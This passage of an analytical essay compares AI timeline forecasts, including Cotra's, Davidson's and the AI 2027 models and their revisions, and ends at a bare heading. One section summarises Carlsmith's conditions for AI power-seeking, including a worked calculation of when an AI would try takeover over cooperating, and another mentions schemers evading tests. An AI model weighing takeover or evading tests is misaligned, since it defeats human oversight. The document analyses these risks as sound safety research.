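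### Checking the inputs

Alexander compares the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's figures:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency gained from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. The 1.3 is a rough summary of Cotra's halving times of two to three and a half years, which work out at 22 to 41 percent a year. Even so, algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year instead of about 30, and this accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra and Davidson also ignored that companies could make training runs last longer.

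They did much better on spending. Cotra had projected a billion-dollar training run for 2025. Alexander thinks she and Davidson more or less predicted the boom in data centres, and that Cotra's forecast of the computation used to train the largest 2025 model was almost exactly right. One of his readers had thought in 2020 that Cotra didn't understand investors, because spending on that scale would need the debt markets as well as venture capital. The debt markets supplied the money, and the reader conceded the point.

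According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's simulation gives a date of 2030. He concludes that one badly estimated parameter can ruin a whole forecast. In his own calculation, Crox both sped up the growth of computation and algorithms and cut the training requirement for full automation, so the result does not isolate the effect of one parameter.

| Change to Davidson's simulation | Date of full automation |
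|---|---|
| None (central inputs) | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 estimate is Crox's average after allowing for slower and faster scenarios. On his figures, the lower requirement matters at least as much as the faster growth.

Crox had much weaker evidence for the lower requirement. He guessed that companies could use the best systems of late 2024 to automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and he estimated those systems had used about 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP. Davidson had assumed that getting from 1 percent of tasks to all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Under that assumption, starting from 2.5 percent implies a requirement of about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10<sup>36</sup>. Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to ground in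 data and considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. With 1 percent, a wider gap and slower growth, full automation moved to about 2035.

The data show that Cotra and Davidson were wrong about algorithms, but they don't establish Alexander's conclusion that fixing this alone brings the date to 2030.

### Other explanations

David Schneider-Joseph blamed a different input in a comment on Alexander's article, and Alexander reprinted the comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026). To judge how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra had looked at how other inventions compare with nature. Dialysis machines, for example, are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels are more efficient than leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have come out much the same in 2000 or 2040, so they aren't evidence about machine learning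 in 2020.

He put Cotra's estimate of the shortfall at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, although her final central figures for the brain and a transformative system differ by only one order of magnitude. The objection holds for either number, and it is more serious if algorithms improve quickly. Over 20 years, progress of 41 percent a year cuts the computation needed about a thousandfold, and progress of 200 percent a year cuts it more than a billionfold. If a comparison could belong to any year in such a period, it can't set the starting point precisely. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had "just missed this".

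A similar worry came up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). One researcher defended biological anchors as flawed but better than every other way of predicting timelines. The researcher was uneasy, though, about the claim that inventions lag behind nature by roughly the same amount in different fields, which rested on an eight-page document. A good test would be to repeat the comparison for the inventions of 1950 or 2000 and see whether the gap is similar across fields. If it is, progress on the chosen measures should also have been about equally fast in each field.

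The same researcher thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she had left out AI's help with AI research, which Davidson later added. Alexander disagrees, because Davidson's addition moved the median only to 2043 and because he thinks this help had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026.

The corrected rate of algorithmic progress is also unsettled. The usual estimate of threefold a year comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes later training and finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold each year. One critic replied that this is too high, partly because small models can learn from the outputs of larger ones, but agreed that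 threefold is probably too low. If MIRI's estimate is even roughly right, the rate Alexander used to correct Cotra is much too low for progress in matching existing abilities.

One advantage of the model is that it lets people have this argument, since each explanation concerns a specific quantity and implies a different correction. But writing the assumptions down did not settle which of them had failed, even in hindsight.

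### Why nobody caught the weak input

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any of the other three main components of her model. Her main source compared six image-recognition models. She knew of one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically, a 2013 survey of six fields, but chose not to examine it in detail. She expected many readers to want to change her numbers.

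Cotra expected a broad task to be harder, so she assumed slower progress than the image-recognition study's 16-month halving time, which is an improvement of about 68 percent a year. Alexander says later research found that progress can instead be ten times faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Some evidence for this was already in the image-recognition study, which, according to Schneider-Joseph, had found halving times of between 25 days and six months on other tasks, most of them harder.

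The forecast would have been wrong even with the unadjusted 16 months, because an improvement of 200 percent a year means halving about every seven and a half months.

Many critics instead attacked the anchors, which were stranger and more fun to argue about. The evolution anchor, for example, treats every animal in history as a tiny worm. Alexander says that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. One critic of his article replied that if an economist's forecast included a chance of the Second Coming and a chance of alien technology, the prime minister should question the rest of the forecast, not be reassured that the two cancelled out. That is a fair complaint about the method, but it doesn't help anyone find the input that was moving the date.

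The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closer to identifying which assumptions mattered. He argued that the result of Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and added briefly that readers should also distrust her forecast for algorithms. He complained that "she spent time on the wrong things." He focused on the wrong input, but he was right that the result depended on one or two of them.

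Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that Cotra had given the training requirement a distribution covering more than 20 orders of magnitude but had used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. He thought this made the model overconfident. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected.

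### How a sensitivity analysis works

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. Cotra invited readers to do this with her program, and Epoch AI built a "playground" for doing the same with Davidson's model.

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. For Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the simplified calculation with her own trends gives a date of about 2044. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms every year brings that date forward by only about a year, because Cotra also limited the total reduction in the requirement to a thousandfold for this anchor, and algorithms would reach that limit in a little over six years. A reader who changed only the rate could decide that algorithmic progress hardly matters, but without the limit, the faster rate moves the date to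 about 2036.

A variance-based analysis varies all the inputs together and measures how much of the spread in the results each one explains. Suppose a developer needs either 7 or 9 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and effective compute grows by either 0.4 or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Gap to close | Slow growth (0.4 a year) | Fast growth (0.8 a year) |
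|---|---|---|
| 7 orders of magnitude | 17.5 years | 8.75 years |
| 9 orders of magnitude | 22.5 years | 11.25 years |

The variance, a standard measure of spread, is 28.9 across the four results. Someone who learned the growth rate would be left with a variance of only 3.9 on average, so the growth rate explains 86 percent of the uncertainty. Learning the size of the gap instead would remove 12 percent. The remaining 1 percent or so depends on the two together. The general formula is:

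*S*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − E[Var(*Y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>)] / Var(*Y*)

*Y* is the output, Var(*Y*) is its variance, *x*<sub>i</sub> is one input, and E[Var(*Y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>)] is the average variance left after learning that input's value. *S*<sub>i</sub> is the first-order Sobol index.

If the modeller now enters slow growth as a fixed value, the gap explains 100 percent of the uncertainty and the growth rate none, though nothing about the world has changed. Hobbhahn's point matters because a variance-based analysis of Cotra's distributions as she entered them would have given algorithmic progress an index of zero.

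*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applied the method to whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough and also need less and less computation for the tasks it can already do. Otherwise, a shortage of either researchers or computing power would hold research back.

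The second condition requires efficiency to grow faster than research staff. The central estimates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Tadepalli gave each of six inputs a distribution based on published evidence, drew 200,000 random combinations, and found that both conditions held in 49 percent of them.

| Input | Share of the uncertainty that learning it would remove |
|---|---|
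| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| How research work is spread across short and long tasks | 2% |
| How well one research task can substitute for another | 2% |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 0% |
| All inputs except efficiency, learned together | 24% |

No combination in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced sustained acceleration, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli concludes that measuring efficiency better is the most valuable thing researchers could do to answer the question. Existing estimates also differ more on efficiency than on any other input, by a factor of ten. Cotra could have used a result like this in 2020 to decide where to spend her time.

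Each index depends on the range that the modeller thought plausible. The index for time horizons is zero because Tadepalli entered a fairly narrow range for their growth, and the condition it affects held in 85 percent of combinations anyway. Learning the exact value would therefore rarely change the answer, but the answer could change a lot if time horizons stopped growing.

Because of the same limitation, others could repeat Cotra's mistake. Alexander suggests that a formal analysis with distributions would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. It probably would have, but a distribution based on the evidence Cotra cited, with halving times of 13 to 36 months, would have given little weight to a halving time of seven and a half months. She would have known to study algorithmic progress further, but not how wrong her estimate of it was.

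### When the structure is wrong

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments and for training new AI models, so the table has no row for either. Either requirement could prevent the acceleration. A sensitivity analysis can rank the parameters in a model, but it can't show whether an omitted quantity matters.

Yudkowsky made a broader objection of this kind to Cotra's model in 2021, in an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy. He compared the model with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power and concluded that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's model to look just as misguided in hindsight, because the first human-level AI would probably use computing power in a way she had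 not imagined. Her numbers for network size and training data might then correspond to nothing in the actual system, in which case estimating them more accurately would not help.

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route to AI would become affordable, without assuming that developers would take it. He argued that by then someone would probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. The date was therefore a soft upper bound, and an unforeseen invention would only make AI arrive earlier.

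This works only if the expensive route can succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it could. He mostly expected a network with GPT-3's design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even if scaled up to the size of the brain. Karnofsky thought something close to the existing designs would probably work, given decades to refine them. Later events favour Karnofsky on this point, because developers have continued to get better systems by using more computation. The same events favour Yudkowsky on the date, which he expected to be earlier than Cotra did.

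Cotra and Karnofsky didn't treat the model's date as an upper bound, though early arrival wouldn't refute the model if it was one. Cotra treated the date as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, several years after the supposed bound. He said he leaned towards later dates because he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone predicting such a large change. That may have been reasonable, but it came from outside the model, so readers couldn't have discovered it by changing the settings in Cotra's program.

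Yudkowsky and Alexander still disagree about whether the structure of Cotra's model failed. Since about 2024, developers have improved their systems by training them to reason and letting them think for longer before they answer. Yudkowsky says this is exactly the sort of change he meant. Alexander thinks it is too small to explain much of an error on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. They disagree partly because "algorithmic progress" can cover almost any improvement. Longer thinking could count as a more efficient use of training computation, in which case Cotra had a parameter wrong, or as a separate way of using computation, in which case she left something out.

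The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* is a clearer example of a model's structure determining its result. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) objected to the forecast's assumption that AI's time horizon might double faster and faster. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one minute or one hour, so better measurements of today's horizon can't change that date. The forecasters published a response, and their later AI Futures Model lets users choose how much easier or harder each doubling gets. They still prefer an accelerating curve, but users can now replace it with steady doubling.

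### Getting 2030 from Cotra's model

Kokotajlo disagreed with some of Cotra's inputs, replaced them with his own and got a date of around 2030. He later said her report was one of the main reasons he moved his forecast from around 2050 to around 2030, and he still praised it after its own date looked wrong. A critic pointed out that Kokotajlo had discarded the biological anchors and supplied his own estimate of the computation required, which was the hardest part of the problem.

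Both descriptions seem accurate. Kokotajlo kept Cotra's method of calculating when growing effective compute would eventually meet a requirement, but he changed the requirement. A model that accepts both sets of inputs is useful for finding out why two people disagree, but the 2030 result is only as reliable as Kokotajlo's inputs.

People may choose a model's inputs because they already like the date it produces. Yudkowsky joked about the "tunable underdetermined parameters" that let Cotra land on 30 years, the distance at which AI forecasters have supposedly always placed human-level AI. Karnofsky answered that the model didn't force anyone to 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and chosen 15 or less. These differences show that the model had no built-in answer, but also that it did little to restrict its users.

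Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the suspicion again in 2026. He suggested that if Cotra had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. He meant that people tend towards answers their colleagues find believable, not that she was dishonest. Alexander replied that she had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and that most of her other inputs had held up, so she had little room to adjust the result. Ngo pointed to Cotra's 2022 update, in which she shortened her timelines for about five reasons. None was simply that algorithms were improving faster. She attributed most of the changes to further thought and conversation rather than to events, so there had evidently been other reasonable ways to get an earlier date in 2020.

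Kokotajlo's case is some evidence against the suspicion that modellers choose inputs to confirm their intuitions. He says he had expected a date of around 2050, so inputs chosen that way should have kept him there. Cotra's case is harder to judge, because she published her final inputs without a record of what she had tried first. Modellers could make this easier to check by writing down each input, with a range and a reason, before they calculate the date.

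## Which format is easier to revise when evidence changes?

Forecasters can revise an input, the structure, or only the conclusion. A reader of Carlsmith's 2021 report can revise an input by changing the first premise's probability from 65 to 80 percent and multiplying the probabilities again. Davidson revised the structure of Cotra's approach by adding AI's contribution to research. In December 2025, Lifland revised only the conclusion. His model estimated that the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's human coders, would arrive in late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032. The AI Futures Project explained that he did this mainly because he suspected undiscovered mistakes in the model and thought training data might run short. He published both dates, so a reader who doesn't share these doubts can use the model's date.

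### From April 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in all of these ways since it published *AI 2027*. The table gives the forecasters' own medians rather than the output of their models.

| Date | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo: 2028 | He moved from 2027 while the team was writing the scenario |
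| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | Lifland: 2030 | The model gave December 2028, and he allowed for errors in it |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 | A new model, in which AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Faster progress on METR's coding tasks |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Two new methods, based on coding uplift and company revenue |
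| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors: 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic |

These milestones are different events. A Superhuman Coder would be as productive as a company's coders would be if there were 30 times as many of them, all as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast. An Automated Coder is similar but somewhat weaker. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste, should arrive later than either.

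Mixing up such figures can make it look as if forecasters changed their views when they didn't. When the December model came out, the Guardian and other newspapers compared its median with the original scenario's 2027, which was the mode, or single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the scenario. The newspapers also treated the default settings on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although they were Lifland's. The forecasters corrected both errors in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

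For a fair comparison, the AI Futures Project asked the old and new models the same question. With every input at Lifland's median, the old model predicted a Superhuman Coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The group divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
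| Slower growth in the company's computing power and workforce | 1 year |
| Treating computation for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the first row's figure came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Much of the rest came from the modellers correcting their own work. Without realising it, they had assumed in the old model that software improvements never get harder to find, so AI that doubled the pace of research would keep it doubled forever. They also found a bug in how the old model estimated AI's help between the present and when a Superhuman Coder arrives.

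Readers could find these mistakes because the equations were written down, but the AI Futures Project took eight months to publish the replacement. In the meantime, its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* said that the group had never told people to trust the model completely and that it used other evidence itself. This is a reasonable defence, but the more the group relies on other evidence, the less a reader learns about its views from the model.

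The April 2026 revision was mostly a change of inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added three recent AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so his general impression of one model may explain as much as a third of the shift.

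By August, the group had two more ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of a simpler uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Not looking makes the agreement more impressive, but the same person still chose the inputs for all three methods.

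The August update also changed the question. The forecasters had been inconsistent about whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and they now excluded any such slowdown. The difference between the April and August medians may therefore not come entirely from new evidence.

### The November 2026 revision

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress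 was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

They could compare this figure with their model's prediction from less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent. A forecaster who had written only that AI would "soon speed up research substantially" could have counted the same news as a success.

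The modelers knew that something in the model was wrong, but not which input to change. They kept the model and its distributions, discarded the simulated paths that did not match METR's estimate, and checked when the remaining paths reached a Superhuman AI Researcher.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 simulated paths have cautious settings and 100 have aggressive ones. Keeping only the paths that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November leaves 18 cautious paths and 20 aggressive ones, or 3.8 percent of the original total. Aggressive settings now make up 53 percent of the sample instead of 10 percent, so the forecast moves earlier even though nobody has changed an input.

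Filtering can only select from paths the model can produce. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the surviving paths will be those whose settings happen to produce the same result. These paths also come from the extremes of distributions that the authors chose partly by intuition, and forecasters have little reason to think hard about whether an unlikely event has a 2 or 4 percent chance until it happens.

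Lifland and colleagues therefore added several simpler extrapolations. One uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's scores on many tests into one number.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
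| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because its AI is already good at research. In the median surviving path, AI had matched the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model also allows for further acceleration as AI automates more work, which the simple extrapolation of taste does not. Also requiring paths to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the predicted dates later, because the remaining paths were accelerating less steeply.

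All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The authors also gave probabilities of 35 to 65 percent that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

They had less success explaining the error. They considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, and one of their leading possible explanations involved coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone. But they called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion.

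The arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why a single surprising number is hard to trace to a cause. AI progress depends on training computation as well as better algorithms. If AI doubles the overall pace only by improving the algorithms, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and Cotra assumed that this matters about as much as labour, in which case labour has to rise by the square of the improvement in algorithms. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration, she used a range of 2 to 3 for that improvement, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raised this to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

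The same reasoning applies to the 1.7-fold estimate. If algorithms normally account for 60 percent of progress, they must now be improving about 2.2 times as fast, which requires 4.7 times as much labour. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November. AI may have been helping engineers far more than he had assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high. Extra labour may also matter more than in Cotra's formula, which would be a structural error. Each explanation fits the number but would require a different correction.

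The last possibility is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can examine how the AI Futures Model uses the 1.7, but they can't examine the main reasons for believing that figure. At the bottom of METR's range, the AI-driven part would be only about 1.24-fold, which would have surprised few people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3.

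In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. A modeller who used this series instead of METR's study might have moved the dates later instead of earlier.

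The November forecast also casts doubt on how much the December 2025 corrections improved the dates. The old model, which had a bug and a mistaken assumption about software, predicted a Superhuman Coder in January 2027, while the corrected one predicted December 2031. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the old model will have been closer. Its known errors pushed the date earlier, and they may have offset others that pushed it later. The modellers were still right to fix the mistakes they found, but doing so did not guarantee a more accurate date.

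### Cotra changes her mind

Cotra revised her timeline in 2022, two years after her model came out. According to Astral Codex Ten, her new median date for transformative AI was 2040, ten years earlier than before. In her update, she raised the probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent.

Some of her reasons correspond to parts of the original model. She had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, which a user could represent by giving more weight to the short-horizon anchor. In the simplified version of her calculation, that anchor alone gives a date of about 2037, so the model could easily produce a date of 2040. Another reason was that she was now forecasting a more specific and somewhat easier milestone, centred on AI that could automate AI research. This change doesn't necessarily mean that she expected any given ability to arrive sooner.

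Cotra had built a detailed model but did not use it for her revision. She presented the new dates as personal ones and supported them with a list of reasons. Readers could dispute any reason, but they couldn't remove one and recalculate the median.

Her November 2026 article is further from the original. It uses only a short chain of multiplications that starts from METR's finding, with no brains, genomes or anchors. Cotra says that simply extrapolating the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive and the article doesn't present it as a new median. Over six years, her question had changed from when someone could afford to imitate a brain to how fast AI was already improving itself, so better estimates of the original inputs would not have produced the new argument.

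### Carlsmith's higher number

Carlsmith's May 2022 revision was much simpler. He added a note to his report raising his estimated probability of catastrophe by 2070 from 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but gave no reason for the increase. He did not change the six premises or their probabilities.

Earlier timelines alone can't explain the change, because with the other original numbers held fixed, even certainty about the first two premises, on timelines and incentives, would raise the product only to 9.9 percent. Carlsmith might have doubled his estimate for the difficulty of alignment from 40 to 80 percent, which gives 10.3 percent. Or he might instead have raised that premise to 50 percent, high-impact failures to 82 percent and disempowerment to 50 percent, which gives 10.1 percent. He might also have become more worried about catastrophes outside the six premises. A funder would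 want to know which it was, because the first change is a reason to fund alignment research, and the second is also a reason to fund preparation for accidents.

Carlsmith could have written six new probabilities in one line. The record is therefore missing because of how he revised his report, and a prose argument with numbered premises doesn't have to be revised that way.

He later changed the argument's structure as well. The original table had no row for the step from having the wrong objectives to seeking power. His essay *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025) divides that step into conditions about the AI's agency, motivations and incentives. The AI must be able to plan and act on its plans, it must care about consequences far enough ahead, and seeking power must look better to it than its other options.

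The last condition depends on the AI's chance of taking over and what it gets by cooperating, as well as on its goals. Suppose an AI expects to get 80 percent of what it wants by cooperating. If it tries to take over, it has a 50 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. This AI has no reason to try, even though its goals differ from ours. Traditional arguments for AI risk tend to assume that the AI could take over very easily, which makes the condition easy to meet. When success is doubtful, people can make the AI safer by giving it more for cooperating or by making a takeover less likely to succeed.

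This improves on the 2021 report and answers part of what Garfinkel and Thorstad had objected to. Carlsmith needed no new data or software to do it. But he didn't connect the conditions to the old probabilities, so the essay can change how a reader thinks about the danger without showing whether 5 or 10 percent is now too high. When he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he still put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits.

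### Maintenance

Once someone has built a model, updating its inputs takes little work. Cotra published her article the day after METR's study, and the AI Futures Project published its much longer analysis four days after that, warning that haste might have caused errors. A four-day gap hardly matters when the relevant dates are months or years away. Outsiders can also update a model, as Crox did when he put newer data into Davidson's simulation.

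Changing a model's structure takes more time, and a small group may have other plans for that time. Lifland and colleagues published their second quarterly update of 2026 late, in August, because they had been finishing another scenario and needed time to program and document the changes. Halstead noted that the model's figures for growth in computing power and staff dated from the previous December, and that he now expected more investment than they assumed. Anyone who used the model in August without reading his comment would have relied on some outdated inputs.

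Models also depend on other people to keep collecting data. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up on measuring time horizons by 2027. Longer tasks cost far more to design, and METR has to pay people to complete them for comparison. Switching to coding uplift made the model less dependent on METR's data, but the new method relies on companies continuing to survey their staff.

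A writer can revise a prose argument the same day in response to a rumour, a conversation or a new argument, without waiting for a new measurement. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz criticises forecasters for waiting for METR when people at Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. He says he had made his major updates earlier and needed only minor ones in November. He may have been right to move sooner, since a modeller who waits for a clean measurement can ignore good informal evidence for months. But updates described only as "major" or "minor" are difficult to score afterwards, whereas anyone can check Kokotajlo's figure of 4 percent.

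## Which decisions need a number and which need an argument?

A revised forecast matters to a funder only if it makes a different option the best one. Suppose a foundation is choosing between a training programme for safety researchers and quick grants to people who can start now. The programme returns 3 units of value per dollar if transformative AI arrives more than eight years from now, and nothing if it arrives sooner, because the students won't be ready. The quick grants return 1 unit in either case. If *p* is the probability that AI arrives after the eight years, the programme's expected return is 3*p*, and it beats the grants when:

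3*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/3

If the programme had started in 2020, its eight years would have ended in 2028. Cotra gave a 15 percent chance of arrival by 2036, so her chance of arrival after 2028 was at least 85 percent, and the programme's expected return was at least 2.55. In 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her chance of arrival by 2036 to 35 percent. With those figures, the expected return would still have been at least 1.95, so the choice would not have changed.

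The quick grants are the better choice only when the chance of arrival within eight years exceeds two thirds. A median more than eight years away can't favour them, since it implies at least an even chance that the students finish in time. A median within eight years isn't enough on its own, since the chance of arrival by then could still be below two thirds.

By November 2026, some forecasts were near that point. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. To prefer the grants, a funder who counts this as transformative AI and accepts the 65 percent figure needs to add only 2 percentage points for the years from 2028 to late 2034. A funder who accepts the 35 percent figure would have to add 32 points, so their choice depends on their estimate for those later years.

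These forecasts are also conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI down. Suppose a funder gives AI an 80 percent chance of arriving within eight years if there is no slowdown, but also sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that delays it beyond then. The probability that the students finish in time is 30 percent plus a fifth of the remaining 70 percent, or 44 percent. That raises the programme's expected return to 1.32, so the funder's view of politics is enough to make the programme the better choice again.

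The threshold also depends on the assumed return of 3 units. If the programme returned 5 units, the threshold would fall to a 20 percent chance of late arrival, and if it returned 1.5, the threshold would rise to 67 percent. A foundation may know less about the return than about AI timelines, in which case it could learn more by checking what earlier training programmes achieved than by commissioning another forecast.

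A foundation can also split its money. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when AI takes longer. With an 85 percent chance of late arrival, dividing the budget equally lowers the expected return from 2.55 to about 1.78 units per dollar, but the foundation gets 0.5 units per dollar instead of nothing if AI comes early. The foundation can use the forecast to calculate how much expected return it would give up, but it still has to decide whether the protection is worth that loss.

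### What the money should be spent on

The example leaves out what the students should learn. If the main danger is that developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want, the students should learn to design better measures. If the main danger is scheming, they should learn to build tests that a deceptive model can't recognise or to read a model's internal workings. Carlsmith's reports help with this choice because they describe how each failure could happen and what might prevent it. A median of 2032 can rule out a research plan that needs 15 years, but it can't show which shorter plan addresses the real problem.

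Regulation raises similar questions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a prose argument about how the United States could slow the development of the most advanced AI. It considers four rules:

- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
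- A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on the risk each company may create, judged by outside assessors, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group considered the last rule, a risk limit, the best in principle. Fixed shares of computing power would gain most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The group wanted that time later, when the danger is greater and better AI could help with safety research. A risk limit would also reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the pause is the easiest rule to enforce, and a risk limit depends on assessors being able to resist pressure from companies and on the government not using their judgements to punish a company it dislikes.

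None of these points depends on a date, and a simulation of AI progress would leave out most of them. The group used its own model to estimate how much some of the rules would slow AI down. But a government could accept all of those estimates and still pick the wrong rule if it misjudged how companies would treat the assessors.

Published research is another example. The group expected regulators to struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, so it proposed that companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety allocation. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Readers can judge this proposal only once an argument has explained the incentive problem it addresses. The group also recognised that companies might keep their best code out of experiments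 they had to publish.

### Six weeks and three days

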